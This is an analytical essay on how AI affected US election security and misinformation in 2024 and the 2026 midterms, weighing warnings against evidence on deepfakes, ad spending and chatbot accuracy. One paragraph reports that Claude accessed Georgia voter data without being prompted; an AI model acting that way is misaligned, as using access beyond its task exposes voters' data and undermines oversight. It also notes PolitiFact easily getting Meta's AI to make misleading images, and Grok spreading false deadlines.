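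Tisler accepts that amateurs might soon be able to carry out attacks that once required a government. But security experts who had used Mythos said that a human researcher could have found the same flaws, so the defences built against human hackers still apply. The most important is a paper record of each vote, which does not depend on software. Nearly every vote now has one that officials can count by hand, whereas in 2016 a quarter had none. States also require backups such as printed ballots and paper lists of voters in case machines fail.

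The argument is strongest for the vote count. However a hacker finds a flaw in a voting machine, changing the machine's total does not change the paper records, though someone still has to check them. The argument is weaker for voter registration systems and public websites, where defence depends on staff who install updates and watch for intruders. An office with one employee may cope with a few attacks a year but fail against hundreds of the same kind. Tisler's distinction helps officials decide which defences to buy, but not how much defence they need, and he too asks for funding on the scale of the years after 2016.

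The midterms of November 3, 2026, were the first test of his argument. One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). Whether AI had any role in these incidents is unclear, but all of them took familiar forms and none did much damage, so the evidence so far favors Tisler.

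The evidence since 2024 is thinner. With CISA mostly absent and federal money for the reporting network gone, fewer people could notice an attack and tell others, and some intrusions are discovered only months later. Fake election websites are especially hard to count. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) cites about 1,300 new web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026 alone, but many may belong to ordinary campaigns and civic groups.

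The election went smoothly after the cuts the Brennan Center had warned about, which complicates its case for funding. Earlier spending may have sustained election offices, or capable attackers may again have chosen not to try, but one smooth Election Day is not enough evidence to tell which.

The federal government put the greatest pressure on election officials in 2026. Fifield and Elkind (2026) reported in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* that, before the vote, the Trump administration threatened to prosecute officials who did not reject ballots from people it had identified as likely noncitizens. Huseman (2026) found in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* that the federal intervention many officials had prepared for never came. Defences against AI would not stop this kind of intimidation,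 because it does not depend on deepfakes.

One episode fits Tisler's argument less well. According to Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026), Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia voter data in October 2026 without a human prompting it to. Hackers have targeted voter data for years, but an AI system accessing it unprompted has no clear precedent in elections. Officials said there was no foul play, so the episode suggests a new kind of failure rather than a new kind of attack.

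## How far the warnings matched what happened

In their February 2025 report, Weiner and his co-authors asked whether the fears and promises about AI in the 2024 election had been overhyped, and answered "Yes and no." Panditharatne and colleagues thought it a stretch to claim that AI had transformed the election for better or worse, but many people had tried it. Foreign governments filled copycat news sites with stories that AI appeared to have written. Campaigns put deepfakes in misleading ads, supporters built networks of political bots, and some election officials had AI draft their social media posts.

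The verdict of "yes and no" is hard to prove wrong. The authors also expected the experiments of 2024 to become an ordinary part of attacking and defending elections within a few years, a forecast that is easier to test. Weiner does not appear to have published a new verdict since.

The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, a March 2025 analysis best credited to the institution, was gloomier. It acknowledged that nobody had found a measurable effect on the outcome of any election, but argued that deepfakes were wearing down public trust.

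### The sceptics and the missing data

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the fears were exaggerated from the start. Campaigns find it hard to change minds with any tool, and a new fake has to compete for attention with everything else online. Party loyalty, often formed early in life, shapes votes far more than the latest video does. In *'Not the AI election'*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) adds that people who wanted to mislead voters didn't need AI. They used false text posts, real footage out of context, and "cheap fakes," authentic clips deceptively edited without AI.

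In a Brookings Institution commentary, *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) think both the alarm and the dismissals go beyond the evidence. They spent months trying to build a database of AI use in political communications and found 71 examples.

None of these writers thinks that AI decided the 2024 election. Simon and Altay list voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials among the more pressing threats to democracy, and Weiner says AI amplifies both. The writers disagree about why AI did so little visible damage, and each explanation leads to a different forecast. Fakes may rarely persuade anyone, the technology may have been too new, safeguards may have held it back, or researchers may have missed most of what happened.

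### Which fakes used AI

The sceptics' best-known number comes from Meta. Nick Clegg, then its president for global affairs, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the 2024 elections. The figure counts fact-checks, so it doesn't measure how many people saw each item, and it leaves out AI content that nobody recognized as AI. The total also seems to cover misinformation on every subject. If only a quarter of it was political, AI's share of political misinformation could have been as high as 4 percent, which is still small.

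Researchers had limited ways to find examples for the Brookings count. Brennen and his colleagues worked with the American Association of Political Consultants, but consultants sent in very few examples, perhaps because voters dislike AI in politics. Research assistants then checked Meta's and Google's ad archives by eye for a small gray line that read "digitally created." Neither company included that label in the data researchers can download, so nobody could search for it automatically. A Purdue University team that also counted posts by ordinary users had just under 500 examples going back to 2017. Three other trackers had fewer than 100 each.

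These counts include only cases that somebody noticed or disclosed, so they set a minimum and can't show whether AI use was rare or common. Brennen and colleagues want platforms to add a yes-or-no field on AI use to their ad data. Machine-readable labels would let researchers count the ads that use AI, even if labels do little for voters.

Several of the most famous fakes of 2024 turned out not to use AI. In one video, a woman claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Analysts traced it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, which had invented the story and staged it with an actor. *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, from R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, describes as a deepfake a video that seemed to show a Pennsylvania election worker destroying ballots. But PolitiFact found that the ballots were fake, and Tuquero groups videos of this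 kind with the staged ones. The Russians appear to have made these videos without AI.

The altered Harris video that Elon Musk shared on X used AI to clone her voice. The Brennan Center attributed it to Russian operatives, which looks like a mistake, since the Harris video that Musk shared in July 2024 came from an American YouTuber who had labeled it a parody. The Atlantic Council (2024) identified Doppelganger as the clearest case of Russia using AI among the operations the Justice Department disrupted that September. Doppelganger promoted some of its websites with AI-generated social media ads. The Atlantic Council also observed that people treated most deepfakes more like memes than evidence.

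In the summer of 2024, Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, gave users false ballot deadlines, which implied that Harris could no longer replace Biden at the top of the Democratic ticket. Clapman (2024) described the error for the Brennan Center in *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information*. AI produced this falsehood, but there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. The Center's later phrase for such cases, "misinformation campaigns orchestrated by chatbots," makes a software error sound deliberate.

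### Cost and reach

Weiner's threat-amplifier claim holds up best on cost. The cloned Biden voice cost next to nothing to produce, and a more recent case involved cheap text. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that some outlets published them. Planting false stories in newspapers used to require people who could write like reporters.

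Lower production costs matter less to groups that already have money. A Russian network that can hire actors does not need a free video generator, and a presidential campaign can pay a skilled editor.

The evidence from 2024 gives much weaker support to warnings about how widely fakes would spread, because making a fake does not give it an audience. A study co-written by Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes. Chang also noted that accounts with large followings used AI less. AI images usually followed a false story rather than starting it. For example, Donald Trump and JD Vance spread the false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, and AI images of it flooded the internet afterward. The images may have made the story more vivid or kept it circulating longer.

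### Effect on votes

Simon and Altay base much of their argument on field experiments, in which researchers send real campaign messages to some voters but not others and compare what the two groups do. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising, then ran nine of their own. In both sets, they found an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. In a later experiment, researchers showed political ads on social media to 2 million persuadable voters for eight months and found small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

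This is strong evidence that a deepfake of a candidate won't move large numbers of people in a general election. If years of professional advertising barely change votes, a fake clip has to be far more persuasive than an ordinary ad to matter. Most fakes also confirm what their audience already believes. Daniel Schiff, who helps run the Purdue database, said the ones critical of candidates extend familiar political narratives, such as Harris as a communist or Trump as a fascist.

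The experiments are less informative about voter suppression because they tested ordinary campaign messages. A fake announcement that a polling place has closed can keep people from voting without changing their opinions. The average effect of zero also applies to general elections, whereas the Biden robocall came in a primary, where voters can't rely on party loyalty to choose a candidate. The sceptics' best evidence therefore does little to weaken the case for banning lies about the voting process, though it does weaken the case for worrying about the fakes that Weiner and Norden would label rather than ban.

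No comparable evidence shows that AI fakes of any kind changed a measurable number of American votes in 2024. The data Brennen and his colleagues describe is too limited to rule out local effects, but that isn't evidence of harm.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

The Brennan Center worried that even fakes that changed no votes would make people doubt everything. One form of this is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once people know fakes are common.

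Politicians tried to dismiss unfavorable evidence as AI-generated. Trump claimed that AI had made a montage of his gaffes released by the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, though the clips were real. He also said that a genuine crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made offensive comments on a porn forum, Robinson blamed AI. An expert told a local television station that faking the comments with AI would be nearly impossible.

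These cases prove that people tried to exploit the liar's dividend, but not that deepfakes made their denials more believable. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare how many people believed each denial with how many would have believed a plain "that's not me" before deepfakes.

As evidence that trust held up, R Street cites the rise in the share of voters who thought officials had run the election well, from 59 percent in 2020 to 88 percent in 2024. That rise is hard to reconcile with a rapid loss of trust, but most of it came from Republicans, whose candidate had just won. Democrats, who lost in 2024, were less inclined to believe claims of fraud, so the election barely tested Weiner and Norden's fear that fakes would feed such claims. The 2026 midterms, in which Republicans lost heavily, are a better test.

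### Whether the warnings helped

Schiff told PolitiFact that the attention from advocates, officials and researchers "did matter," and that deepfake detection, public awareness and outright bans had all helped. OpenAI and Meta each said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Those refusals did not necessarily prevent deception, since many of the users may have wanted a joke and others could have gone to a less strict tool. PolitiFact easily got Meta's AI to produce images that could have supported the pet-eating story.

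There is even less evidence that state laws had an effect. Twenty states restricted deceptive AI content in elections by the end of 2024, but R Street found no documented case of enforcement. The closest case was in Indiana, where Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an ad with an altered image that showed his opponent, Jennifer McCormick, in front of supporters holding signs against gas stoves. The ad lacked the disclaimer that state law required. The campaign added one, kept running the ad and was not penalized. R Street also found no clear evidence that unlabeled deepfakes were rarer in states with such laws. R Street opposes further restrictions on speech, but nobody has produced figures that contradict its findings.

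R Street gives more credit to an alert public. In August 2024 Trump posted fake images of Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing him. Internet users questioned them at once, and Swift later endorsed Harris and said the fakes had contributed to her decision to speak publicly. R Street attributes the public's alertness to the heavy attention that the media, lawmakers and election officials had given to deepfakes. If R Street is right, the warnings were more than mere panic, and people like Weiner helped make their own predictions less accurate by issuing them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because there is no comparable election without the warnings.

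### The test of 2026

Even some people who found the 2024 fears exaggerated expected worse in 2026. R Street's *AI and Elections* raised the possibility that the harmful effects would arrive that year. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned that the absence of a catastrophe "should not be mistaken for stability." Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side, probably the Republicans, would do most of the AI campaigning.

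Spending on AI-generated political ads did grow enormously between the 2024 and 2026 cycles. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle. Its report *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 AI-generated ads and $80 million in spending by early September 2026. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) put the count at 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a figure of $187 million and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

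The totals include ads that only partly used AI, and they probably miss many other AI ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle above $7 billion by late October, so AI ads accounted for less than 3 percent of it. Still, buying airtime solves the problem of reach that limited AI fakes in 2024, because a campaign that buys it doesn't need its video to go viral.

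The content was mostly familiar attack advertising with invented footage. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes an ad that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." Another showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him "don't say affordable." She never said this. The ad had no disclaimer, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). In Georgia, Mike Collins's campaign ran a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. A Collins spokesperson told reporters that the campaign would be "at the forefront" of new tactics, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

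Weiner and Norden had proposed in 2023 to begin regulation with paid campaign ads, which is where AI use grew. Disclosure, their preferred remedy, had limited success. Only 27 percent of the 220 ads told viewers about the AI, although most states required some kind of disclaimer. Those figures do not separate ads that broke a law from ads that no law covered. Public disapproval wasn't much of a deterrent either, although 95 percent of likely voters in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

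Despite that spending, the ads had no visible effect on the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, beat Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. One of the deepfakes from that race had drawn national attention in September. It is unknown how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes, and a strong year for Democrats could have hidden a modest loss of votes. But spending on AI ads had grown more than 3,000-fold, and the party that used them most lost badly. This fits Simon and Altay's view that persuasion is hard better than it fits the view that AI was too new to matter in 2024.

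### Chatbots as a source of election information

More voters also used AI to get answers. For an August 2026 brief, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on hypothetical questions about conspiracy theories, spotting deepfakes, and requests for deceptive images such as a dumpster full of ballots. Ahmed, who worked on the study, wrote that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore get a useless answer.

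Their answers to practical questions about voting were better. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found most answers on when, where and how to vote, and on who is eligible, were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish. That still leaves roughly one answer in 12 to 20 wrong, and a wrong answer can keep someone from casting a valid vote. How many people this affects depends on what counts as using AI. Only 8 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In the consultants' survey, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine, which many may not have been looking for.

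These errors fit the threat-amplifier idea less well than attack ads do. Voters have long received bad information from neighbors and outdated websites, but a chatbot can repeat one mistake to thousands of people without anyone intending to mislead them. Even the stronger deceptive practices laws that Weiner supports would not cover an honest error. Campaigns have also begun using chatbots to talk with voters, and Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that the chatbots may make promises the candidate never approved.
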